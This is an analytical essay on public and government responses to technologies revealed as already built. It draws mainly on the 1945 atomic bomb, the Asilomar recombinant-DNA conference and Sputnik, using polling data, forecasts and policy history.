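# How publics and governments respond when a transformative technology is revealed as already built

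## What counts as a fait accompli, and what to look for in the response

A fait accompli is something already done when others learn of it, so they can respond but can no longer decide whether it happens. Technologies sometimes reach the public this way. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and used it before most Americans had heard of it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui disclosed that the first gene-edited babies had already been born. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it had finished and was keeping from general release. In each case, the practical questions are how people and governments react, how fast, and whether they come to accept the technology.

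Two events thirty years apart show the difference between hearing about a technology afterwards and arguing about it beforehand. On 6 August 1945, President Harry Truman's *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima* (1945) told Americans that an American aircraft had dropped an atomic bomb on a Japanese city sixteen hours earlier. Truman added that more bombs were in production and stronger ones were in development. In her introduction to a reprint of the text, titled *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (White House, 1945), Jennifer Keene writes that most of the country learned of the weapon from this statement.

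In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. They were 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, according to Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Leading researchers had suspended the riskiest experiments the year before, and the participants had to decide whether to resume them. Nobody had yet put the technique to practical use, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind physical barriers, such as airlocks and filtered cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside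 a laboratory. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stricter containment. The participants deferred a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### Asilomar, the contrast case

News of recombinant DNA came out in stages, each to a larger circle. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to object, and Berg shelved the experiment (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, which covers the European side, describes how about eighty people at a school in Erice, Sicily, spent an evening that same summer arguing over the hazards. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a scientific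 conference that he and Stanley Cohen had copied recombinant DNA in living bacteria, and the chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the dangers. In July 1974 *Science* and *Nature* printed letters from Berg's study group calling for a pause.

Newspaper readers also had some warning. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, says the notion of "genetic engineering" was already widespread in the press by the early 1970s.

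The contrast with 1945 has limits, though, because Asilomar came rather late for the technique of recombinant DNA, even if it was early for the uses. Yi's chronology puts the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species in October 1971, the Cohen–Boyer experiment in March 1973 and Stanford's patent application in November 1974, all before the conference.

### Reveals and routes of disclosure

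A reveal is the moment when a finished technology, or a capability far beyond what people expected, becomes publicly known. The atomic bomb's reveal took place in a single morning in Washington, but recombinant DNA never had a clear one.

The route of disclosure is how the technology is revealed, and it affects a good deal, starting with who chooses the timing and who gives the first account. In an official announcement such as Truman's, a government does both. A scientist's announcement has no state behind it, so other scientists are free to condemn it immediately. A company can make a technology available to everyone through a product release, as OpenAI did with the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It can also choose a restricted release, giving a model only to selected organisations, so that most people have to judge something they cannot try. A rival's demonstration, like the Soviet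 launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, leaves the surprised government explaining why it was behind. In a leak, such as Edward Snowden's in 2013, the builders lose control of the timing and usually of the story, while in an accident nobody chooses the timing.

Routes also mix. Cohen wanted to keep quiet about the 1973 experiment until the paper was out; Boyer announced it anyway.

### Secrecy, surprise and irreversibility

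People who call something a fait accompli often have three different complaints in mind: secrecy (the builders hid it), surprise (nobody saw it coming) and irreversibility (nobody can undo it). Any of these can occur without the others.

A project can be secret from one group and known to another. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spying undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. American voters did not know about the weapon while its secrets were reaching the Soviet government.

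A technology can surprise the public even if it was never secret. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3, a type of language model that OpenAI had described in print in 2020. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) point out that the new element in 2022 was a simple web page where anyone could try it. Earlier models had come out through technical papers or limited access for programmers. Specialists therefore encountered the technology years before everyone else. Secrecy also does not guarantee surprise, since a government can hide a weapon that every rival assumes it has.

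Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to pin down, because some parts of a technology are easier to take back than others. In 1972 Mertz made recombinant molecules that could in theory have multiplied in bacteria or in mammalian cells. She never tried it, and sterilised them in an autoclave. But she could not take back the method for making them, which she and Ronald Davis published that November and Cohen and Boyer built on within months. Similarly, a state can dismantle a bomb, but people will still know that bombs work. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The birth of a gene-edited child is permanent, and it would be grotesque even to speak of undoing it, although a government can still prevent a second such birth.

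### Acting early, acting late

The standard account of why timing matters is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives generative AI as a current example, since many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. The paper also pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

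Governments may still be able to control a finished technology fairly easily if it is revealed soon after it is built and before it is widely used. On Collingridge's account, a technology becomes hard to change as it becomes entrenched, meaning that the rest of society comes to depend on it, and a finished technology can be hardly entrenched at all. No industry or household relied on the atomic bomb in August 1945, and no clinic relied on gene-edited embryos in 2018. Part of the dilemma still applies to a fait accompli, because only the builders were involved in the early period, when change was easiest, and outsiders have not had time to learn about the technology. A product release to millions of people shortens the time in which control is still fairly easy, which is one reason to treat the dates of building, reveal and wide use separately.

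*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list several of the remedies. One is corrigibility, which means preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find and fix. Another is keeping options open, so that no one depends on a single design. Many small plants, for instance, leave more room to change course than a few enormous ones. This advice applies to the years before a reveal, when secrecy keeps outsiders from urging the builders to follow it.

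### Focusing events and policy windows

Collingridge's argument is about how hard it is to change a technology. Whether anyone tries to change it depends on attention, and the useful ideas about attention come from political science.

A focusing event is a sudden, striking event that draws public and policymakers' attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it precisely enough to study, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists Birkland's conditions: the event is sudden and fairly rare; it does harm or shows that harm could come; the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community; and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a textbook example.

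Reveals meet these conditions to varying degrees. When a leak exposes a government's own programme, some officials have known about it for years, so they and the public don't learn of it at the same time. When doctors announce a healthy baby conceived by a new method, the only apparent harm is what people imagine will follow. Scholars disagree about how broadly to apply the term "focusing event". Rauchfleisch and colleagues extend it to staged occasions and count the launch of ChatGPT as one. DeLeo and colleagues use the narrow sense and exclude even COVID-19, because experts expected a pandemic and its harms built up over a long period. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland likewise called Kingdon's original depiction too broad. The broad sense is probably good enough for comparing reveals, provided we follow Birkland in speaking of *potential* focusing events, since nobody can know beforehand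 how much attention an event will draw.

Attention matters for law because of what Kingdon called policy windows, short periods in which a law or institution can be approved that could not be approved before or after. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that a window opens when three normally separate streams meet: problems that officials recognise, worked-out proposals, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

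Many striking events do not open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which draw attention but do not often change policy. A fait accompli adds another difficulty, because officials who did not know the technology existed are unlikely to have a bill ready. Kingdon's second stream, the supply of policy proposals, then lags well behind the problem. Still, shock can make people willing to discuss a wider range of options. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even if most of them then fail.

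### Backlash, legitimacy and binding rules

Three outcomes are worth tracking separately after a reveal. The first is backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition to the technology or to those who built it, visible in polls, protest, boycotts or condemnation by peers. Backlash is easy to mismeasure because average opinion can shift even when few individuals change their views. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months and found the tone growing more critical because more sceptical people joined the conversation later. The early enthusiasts had mostly not changed their minds.

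Legitimacy is acceptance that the builders had the right to do what they did and may continue. It is different from liking the result. A diabetic can be glad of insulin made by engineered bacteria and still think a few laboratories had no right to decide alone to make such bacteria. Openness does not guarantee legitimacy, as Asilomar showed. Its organisers limited the agenda to how researchers should do the work, leaving out whether they should do it at all and how to prevent military misuse. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead. Critics have since called the meeting technocratic and exclusionary. Mertz, who had left the field by then, thought the decision belonged to society and was "not for us, as scientists, to decide".

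A binding rule is a law, order or condition backed by penalties, as opposed to a statement, guideline or voluntary commitment. The Asilomar statement was voluntary. Berg and colleagues urged individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes. Government guidelines followed, but Yi records that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached them in the race to clone the insulin gene, so the date of a rule is weak evidence of when people began to obey it.

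Backlash need not produce rules, partly because officials listen selectively. Signé cites research on the United States Congress in which public attention to AI drew lawmakers' attention when it concerned economics but not when it concerned ethics. Rules can also come without much backlash, when the builders ask for them or when officials want to get ahead of public anger. Some of the scientists at Asilomar, for example, worried that if they looked careless, governments might ban the research altogether.

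### Questions to put to each case

Cases differ in who revealed the technology. With recombinant DNA, the researchers did. Berg's laboratory showed restraint by halting its work on tumour viruses, and this allowed Cohen and Boyer, who used safer material, to clone genes before it could.

*Who already knew?* Usually someone did, though not always the people one would expect. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined Cohen and Boyer in 1973 to clone frog DNA in bacteria, and Berg found out only after they had finished. *The New York Times* reported the experiment the next year, a few weeks before the public call for a pause.

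*Who was harmed, or felt threatened?* These can be different people. Blood tests showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to the monkey virus, but no one reported an illness. In Britain the fear came from a separate event in March 1973, when smallpox from a London laboratory infected a visiting technician and spread to others, two of whom died. Peterson connects that scare with the especially strong British support for the pause.

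How far a case is a fait accompli depends most on what could still be stopped. In 1975, most of the applications and all of the riskiest experiments could still be stopped, so the people at Asilomar had a real decision to make.

*How long did the first binding rule take?* Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder of such work, essentially banned the experiments named in the July 1974 letter and set up a working party, whose report reached Parliament in January 1975. If losing a grant counts as a penalty, the ban was a binding rule, and it came within about six months of the letter. When to start counting is a matter of judgement. Counting from the reveal is fair to legislators who knew nothing until then, but much too lenient on officials who had known for years.

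## The atomic bomb, 1945

Very few American officials had known about the atomic bomb for long when it became public. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, once counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of the weapon. President Franklin Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, who learned of the project only after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 made him president. According to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the project's leaders kept Congress out partly because they feared that politicians who knew what the money was for would decide it was a waste and stop paying.

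### A secret with 130,000 employees

At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* compares its plant and payroll to those of the American car industry. Conditions were bad and workers kept leaving, so around half a million people worked on it in total. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion. The United States was spending that much on the war every nine days, which must have made the project's cost easier to hide.

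The army kept the secret mainly by telling each worker only what the job required. Wellerstein guesses that about 1 per cent of the employees knew they were working towards an atomic weapon. Groves wanted the same rule for the scientists, but Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, persuaded him that progress depended on letting senior scientists from different fields talk to each other. Oppenheimer set up regular colloquia at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the scientists designed the bomb.

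The science was public. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and published almost immediately. The following April, *The New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions. Then prominent physicists stopped publishing, and by Ord's account Soviet scientists noticed the missing names in 1940 and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. By 1943 Soviet spies were supplying details of the reactor work. Moscow therefore knew about the project roughly two years before Truman did, and Stalin seemed oddly unimpressed when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a terrible new weapon.

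### The announcement and the Smyth Report

The government had time to plan how it would reveal the bomb, and officials drafted Truman's statement before he left for Potsdam. On 6 August, while Truman was still at sea on the way home, the acting press secretary, Eben Ayers, handed reporters the statement at 11 a.m., according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006). In it, Truman called Hiroshima an important army base and described the attack as repayment for Pearl Harbor, so Americans heard a justification for the bomb as they learned that it existed. He also began to set policy by declining to disclose how the United States made the bomb and promising to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power at home.

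Six days later, before Japan had surrendered, the US government published a technical history of the project. Groves had commissioned it from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, and it became known as the Smyth Report. It explained the purpose of the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, how a chain reaction works, and the basic methods of separating uranium and making plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of crushing a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives, which the plutonium bomb needed to work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014) quotes Wellerstein's remark that he can think of no parallel to a state using a superweapon and then immediately publishing a book on how it was made.

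Groves had a practical reason for publishing the Smyth Report. He expected the scientists to return to universities after the war and take their knowledge with them. If the government published what would leak anyway, it could make clear what was still secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists soon had a Russian translation. Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what their spies had already told them, with one exception. The first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can stop the chain reaction, and the second printing omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two printings sentence by sentence, noticed the omission, and realised that the problem was important.

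By then the bombing itself had revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible, which was more valuable than any of these details. Until 6 August 1945 nobody outside the project could be certain of this, and a government that paid for a bomb risked spending a fortune on nothing. After Hiroshima, any government with enough money and uranium knew that the effort could succeed.

### The Franck Report

Two months earlier, some of the project's own scientists had argued that how the United States revealed the bomb could matter more than its effect on Japan. The Interim Committee, eight men, most of them top officials, handled policy on the weapon under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without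 warning. When the news reached the project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists there formed their own committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, and finished their report on 11 June.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium on its own territory. An industrial lead would not protect the United States either, because a country with fewer bombs might be more tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few cities. The only protection the committee could see, apart from an international agreement, was to disperse those cities.

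The main goal was therefore an agreement, and the committee thought only a lack of mutual trust stood in its way. That made the way the bomb was revealed "of great, perhaps fateful importance". If the United States prepared the bomb in secret and then suddenly dropped it on a city, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. Franck and his colleagues proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, the wartime alliance. If Japan still refused to surrender after an ultimatum, the United States could then use the bomb, provided its allies and its own public approved.

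The Franck Report is famous for proposing a demonstration of the bomb, but it also argued that if an international agreement was unlikely, the United States should delay revealing that it had the weapon for as long as it could. The committee thought other governments would be slower to join a race while they were guessing whether the bomb worked. It expected the race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration, and thought other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

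On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its decision to use the bomb without warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says it is unclear how much the administration discussed the scientists' report.

The report's signatories doubted that Americans would support using the bomb on civilians if they understood its effects. They expected other nations to be horrified and to lose confidence in the United States, and they also expected an arms race.

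### American opinion in 1945

Early polls on the use of the bomb went heavily against the scientists. Gallup asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" and found that 85% approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. A trend table in Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to 10–15 August, around Japan's surrender. A later Gallup article attributes the same result to a poll of 24–29 August, after the war was over. Either way, people answered within about three weeks of first hearing of the bomb, and they associated it with victory.

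In September, Elmo Roper ran a survey for *Fortune* magazine that offered more choices than yes or no. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), a compilation of results from several polling organisations, gives the figures as *Fortune* released them on 30 November.

| What the United States should have done | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs at all | 4.5% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated region first, then one on a city only if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% |
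| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

About one American in seven supported something close to the Franck committee's proposal, while considerably more regretted that the war had ended before the air force could drop more bombs.

But Franck and his colleagues had made their prediction conditional on the public understanding what the weapon did. In September 1945 most Americans knew little about its effects on people, and their president had described the target as an army base. Approval may also have fallen slightly by the end of the year. In late August, 69% told Gallup that the development of the bomb was a good thing and 17% a bad thing. In a Gallup poll released on 1 December, 52% were glad of the discovery and 34% wished that nobody had ever made it. The questions differ enough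 that wording might explain most of the change.

Many Americans feared another world war. In a National Opinion Research Center poll released on 8 December, 83% saw a very real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's city people in such a war, and 59% saw a very real danger of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years. But when Gallup asked in October for the most important problem facing the country over the next year, only 2% named control of the bomb, while 42% named jobs and 32% named strikes.

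There was also little sign of a backlash against the builders. Truman's approval rating was 82% in the autumn, down only slightly from 87% in July. None of these questions covered whether the government had been entitled to spend two billion dollars in secret, so they measure approval of the bombing much better than they measure legitimacy.

### "I let the government worry about it"

The Social Science Research Council planned a large study, funded through Cornell University, with interviews in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, but half were not at all worried about it and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

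Most of the people who were not worried about the bomb did not think they were safe from it. Only about one in seven of them gave a reason such as the American monopoly or the hope of a defence. The rest had other things to do or felt the matter was out of their hands. One man was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples and saw no reason to think about the bomb. Another knew it could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." Eberhart thought a threatening incident would quickly change such views.

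The study also helps explain a contradiction in the earlier polls. In October 1945, 71% of Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb and 17% wanted to put it under the control of the United Nations Security Council, yet 65% thought other nations would develop bombs anyway. Support for international control was higher when the question left out the word "secret". Asked how a world organisation could best stop countries from using the bomb, 54% chose a kind of world government that could forbid every nation, including the United States, to make it. Eberhart found that most people understood UN control to mean handing the secret to foreigners, and that a third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Franck and his colleagues had been certain that Americans, once they learned what nuclear weapons could do, would support every attempt to make their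 use impossible. Many Americans did support this in general terms, but they resisted the particular step that an agreement required.

### Reactions in Britain and Canada

The bomb surprised British newspaper reporters as much as anyone else, The Conversation notes, although British scientists had worked on it. The day after Hiroshima, the research organisation Mass Observation sent investigators into the streets, where passers-by called the use of the bomb "devilish", "awful" and "dreadful", according to The Japan Times. Mass Observation also asked its panel of volunteer writers to describe in detail how they and the people they met felt about the bomb. *Mass observing the atom bomb* (Langhamer, 2018) concludes from the replies that the bomb profoundly changed how people in Britain understood the past, the present and their political future. The panel was self-selected and not meant to represent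 the country.

People in representative samples gave calmer answers. In Canada, 77% thought the Allies should have used the bomb against Japan and 12% thought they should not. In Britain, 52% believed the discovery made another world war less likely and 12% believed it made one more likely. The questions differed, though, and a person could be horrified by the bomb and still hope it would keep the peace.

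The Franck committee had predicted that the United States would lose the confidence of its allies as well as its rivals. By November 1945, 35% of the British felt less friendly towards the United States than a year earlier, and 9% felt more friendly. The bomb may have contributed, but the United States had also abruptly ended its wartime aid to Britain, which seems at least as likely a cause.

### The long decline in approval

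American approval of the bombings is now much lower than in 1945, but it has not fallen steadily. Gallup's trend table has no figure between 1945 and 1990, when approval was 53%. Approval stayed between 53% and 59% in every later reading up to 2005, when 57% approved and 38% disapproved. By then Gallup was asking people to judge the bombings "looking back." In a 2015 Pew Research Center telephone survey, 56% called the bombings justified and 34% did not.

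Support was lower in June 2025, when 35% of Americans called the bombings justified, 31% called them unjustified and a third were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025). Unlike the 2015 survey, this one offered "not sure" as an answer, and most likely some people who would once have said "justified" chose it. But among those who gave a view, the share calling the bombings justified also fell, from about 62% in 2015 to about 53% in 2025, so the new option probably does not explain the whole decline. Men were far more likely than women to call the bombings justified (51% against 20%), and more adults under 30 called them unjustified (44%) than justified (27%).

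Some scholars see this trend as evidence of a growing taboo against nuclear weapons. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, presents a survey that challenges this interpretation. Researchers asked people about other ways of ending the war and how they would weigh the costs. Most still supported the attacks but wished the government had explored alternatives. The researchers found that these answers reflected no ethical objection to using nuclear weapons or killing enemy civilians, only a preference for whatever would win the war and save American lives.

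Other polls fit this fairly well. In 2005, 80% of Americans thought the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of using them. When the polling firm YouGov repeated Roper's question in 2015, support for bombing the cities as in 1945 had fallen to 28%. According to Old Magazine Articles' *Hiroshima*, the most popular answer, at 32%, was to demonstrate the bomb first, as the Franck committee had proposed. Another 15% would not have used it at all. Support for a demonstration had grown more than support for not using the bomb. The Stanford result concerns how people reason about losses in a war that the country won, so it doesn't explain why younger adults, who learned of that war at school, have turned against the bombings.

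Americans have accepted living with the bomb but do not like it. In 1998, 61% told Gallup that its development had been a bad thing, nearly the reverse of the result in August 1945. In Pew's 2025 survey, 69% said nuclear weapons had made the world less safe and 10% said safer. Japanese opinion was always different. In a 1991 survey cited by Pew Research Center, 63% of Americans but only 29% of Japanese said the bombings were a justified means of ending the war.

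### Congress decides who controls atomic energy

Officials surprised by a finished technology usually have no legislation ready, but the War Department, which had built the bomb, did. Its lawyers had drafted a bill for the Interim Committee before Hiroshima, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in Congress on 3 October 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have created a powerful commission on which serving military officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches.

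On the same day Truman sent Congress a message asking for immediate talks on international control, licences for private companies, and a commission to administer a national policy on atomic energy. Time gave most weight to his admission that scientists elsewhere already knew the essential theory. It also described a "gathering revolt" among American scientists, who feared that a policy built on secrecy would hinder ordinary physics research. One group, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, was still under army security rules when it argued in a statement that the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible, and that other countries could make one in two to five years.

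The House Committee on Military Affairs heard Groves on 9 October and Leo Szilard, one of the Franck Report's signatories, on 18 October. The scientists campaigned against the bill and then for a rival one that put civilians in charge, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it for the campaign. Its release would show that the scientists had seen the political problem before the bombs fell.

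The army agreed to the report's publication but made cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, compared the versions and found that the censors had removed the sentence about the "fateful importance" of the bomb's first reveal and the warning that introducing the weapon this way might destroy all chance of an agreement. Neither passage contained technical information. Someone had also inked over a sentence in the original so thoroughly that Wellerstein deciphered it only in 2014. As far as he can make out, it expressed the fear that other nations would regard the United States as "a nascent Germany" after an unannounced attack. The version that the *Bulletin* printed in May 1946 therefore lacked some of the plainest statements of the argument while Washington was discussing international control.

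McMahon's side largely won. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima, and a commission of five civilians took over the bomb programme from the army on 1 January 1947. This was quick for so large a change. It did not require the public to be especially alarmed, because the government itself wanted a law, a draft already existed, and an organised group of experts knew what they wanted to change in it.

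The Act also made secrecy permanent. Shapin points out that government secrets had been temporary before the Manhattan Project. Congress created a category, "restricted data", for all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to harm the United States or to help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death. The category applied no matter who had produced the information, and people later called atomic knowledge "born secret".

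Scientists had told politicians that much of the knowledge behind the bomb was already in print, that Soviet physicists would soon work out the rest, and that sweeping secrecy would also slow American work. Congress was not persuaded. When a physicist with no access to secrets published an article on how to make an atom bomb, the new Atomic Energy Commission could neither censor nor approve it without suggesting that at least some of it was accurate. The commission's standard answer became "no comment".

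The scientists won civilian control, but they also got a much wider secrecy law than most of them wanted. Congress argued over who should run atomic energy and who could talk about it, and almost nobody seriously proposed giving up the technology.

### The Baruch Plan

Plans for an international agreement raised the same choice between controlling knowledge and controlling materials. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a government committee in spring 1946, favoured controlling materials, because thousands of tons of uranium ore are hard to hide and information spreads easily. An international authority would own the mines, plants and stockpiles, and spread them geographically to keep a strategic balance. When the plan was fully in force, "no nation will be the legal owner of atomic weapons", and the United States would have given up nearly all of its advantage. The committee thought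 this loss was justified because the plan would remove the danger of surprise attack.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to present the American position, took the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added conditions that no great power could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to ban all atomic weapons first. The effort to agree on international control failed within a few years because the Americans would not disarm on a promise and the Soviets would not open their territory to inspectors while only the United States had bombs.

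Franck and his colleagues would have expected this failure, but it doesn't prove their explanation. They thought surprise use would destroy trust between the great powers, but those powers already had little trust in each other. Groves had treated the Soviet Union as a future enemy throughout the war, and Stalin had been spying on an ally. Shapin blames political contingency, muddle and the mistrust of the early Cold War. American opinion was another obstacle, since any plan that appeared to give away the secret would have been hard to get through Congress. A demonstration on a barren island might have improved the atmosphere, but the great powers would still have disagreed over who should disarm first.

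### The Soviet bomb and the forecasts

The prediction of an arms race proved almost exactly right. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet programme under a special committee with first claim on the country's resources, led by Lavrentiy Beria, who also ran the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry. The programme had existed since before the German invasion, but as late as 1943 it had only about 20 scientists. Ord attributes the expansion to Hiroshima's proof that a bomb was feasible. This weakens the case for the Franck committee's best-known recommendation, a demonstration in the desert, because a successful one would have given Stalin the same proof. The committee's less famous advice, to reveal nothing, might have gained some time, although Soviet spies were already well placed to report that the bomb worked.

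On 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when this would happen, most of which predicted a later date. The table lists them alongside the Franck committee's estimate and the answer that ordinary Americans gave to *Fortune*.

| Forecaster | Date | Time until another country, usually the Soviet Union, had the bomb |
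|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace |
| Szilard, to the House | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, if the work was completely secret |
| American public | Published November 1945 | Less than five years (53%) |
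| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About five years |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Forecasters with more access to secrets tended to make worse predictions about the Soviet bomb. Groves knew, unlike most scientists, that the Americans and their partners had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and heavy industry were the main obstacles. But he did not account for Stalin's ability to strip factories from occupied Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and starve the civilian economy to pay for the bomb. Espionage also helped the Soviets, and Groves seems to have left it out of his estimates, even though he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

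The more accurate forecasters were partly lucky. Physicists correctly judged that Soviet scientists could manage the physics, but other work determined how long the bomb took. Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb": a working reactor, one test or a usable stockpile. Five years was a popular estimate, and people who gave it in 1945 were still forecasting five more years in 1948. Of the *Fortune* respondents, 40% thought Russia would be first, but 29% named Germany and 7% Japan, both defeated and under Allied occupation.

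The Soviet government did not announce its test. American monitoring detected it, and on 23 September 1949 Truman announced that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had reasons to keep quiet, including the fear that the United States might attack before they had built up a stockpile, and Soviet officials were astonished that the Americans had found out. The news shocked nearly everyone in the United States, including people whose forecasts had been about right. It ended Washington's hope of keeping the bomb from the Soviets, but the secrecy law stayed in place, now to help the United States stay ahead in building better bombs.

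## Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet government kept quiet about its first atomic bomb, but it announced its first satellite within three hours. Soviet engineers launched Sputnik, a metal sphere slightly larger than a basketball, from Kazakhstan at 10:26 p.m. Moscow time on 4 October 1957. Radio Moscow broadcast the news at 1:22 the next morning. By then, NASA notes, the satellite had passed over the United States twice without anyone noticing. It circled the earth about every hour and a half, and anyone with a shortwave receiver could hear it beep.

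### Public plans and secret estimates

In October 1954 an international scientific council meeting in Rome called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, an earth science programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite, and the Soviet Union soon announced the same. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported the first successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents. The same type of rocket, the R-7, put Sputnik into orbit. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) reminded readers that the press had already reported the plan to launch a satellite.

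American intelligence expected the Soviets to launch a satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, shows that the agency estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. In July, a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would be in September or October. Ryan and Keeley were defending their publisher's record, but they quote dated, specific estimates. But the CIA did not know the day, and on 30 September it circulated a report that made a launch seem some way off. In an internal review in 1958, the agency admitted it had said that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they would.

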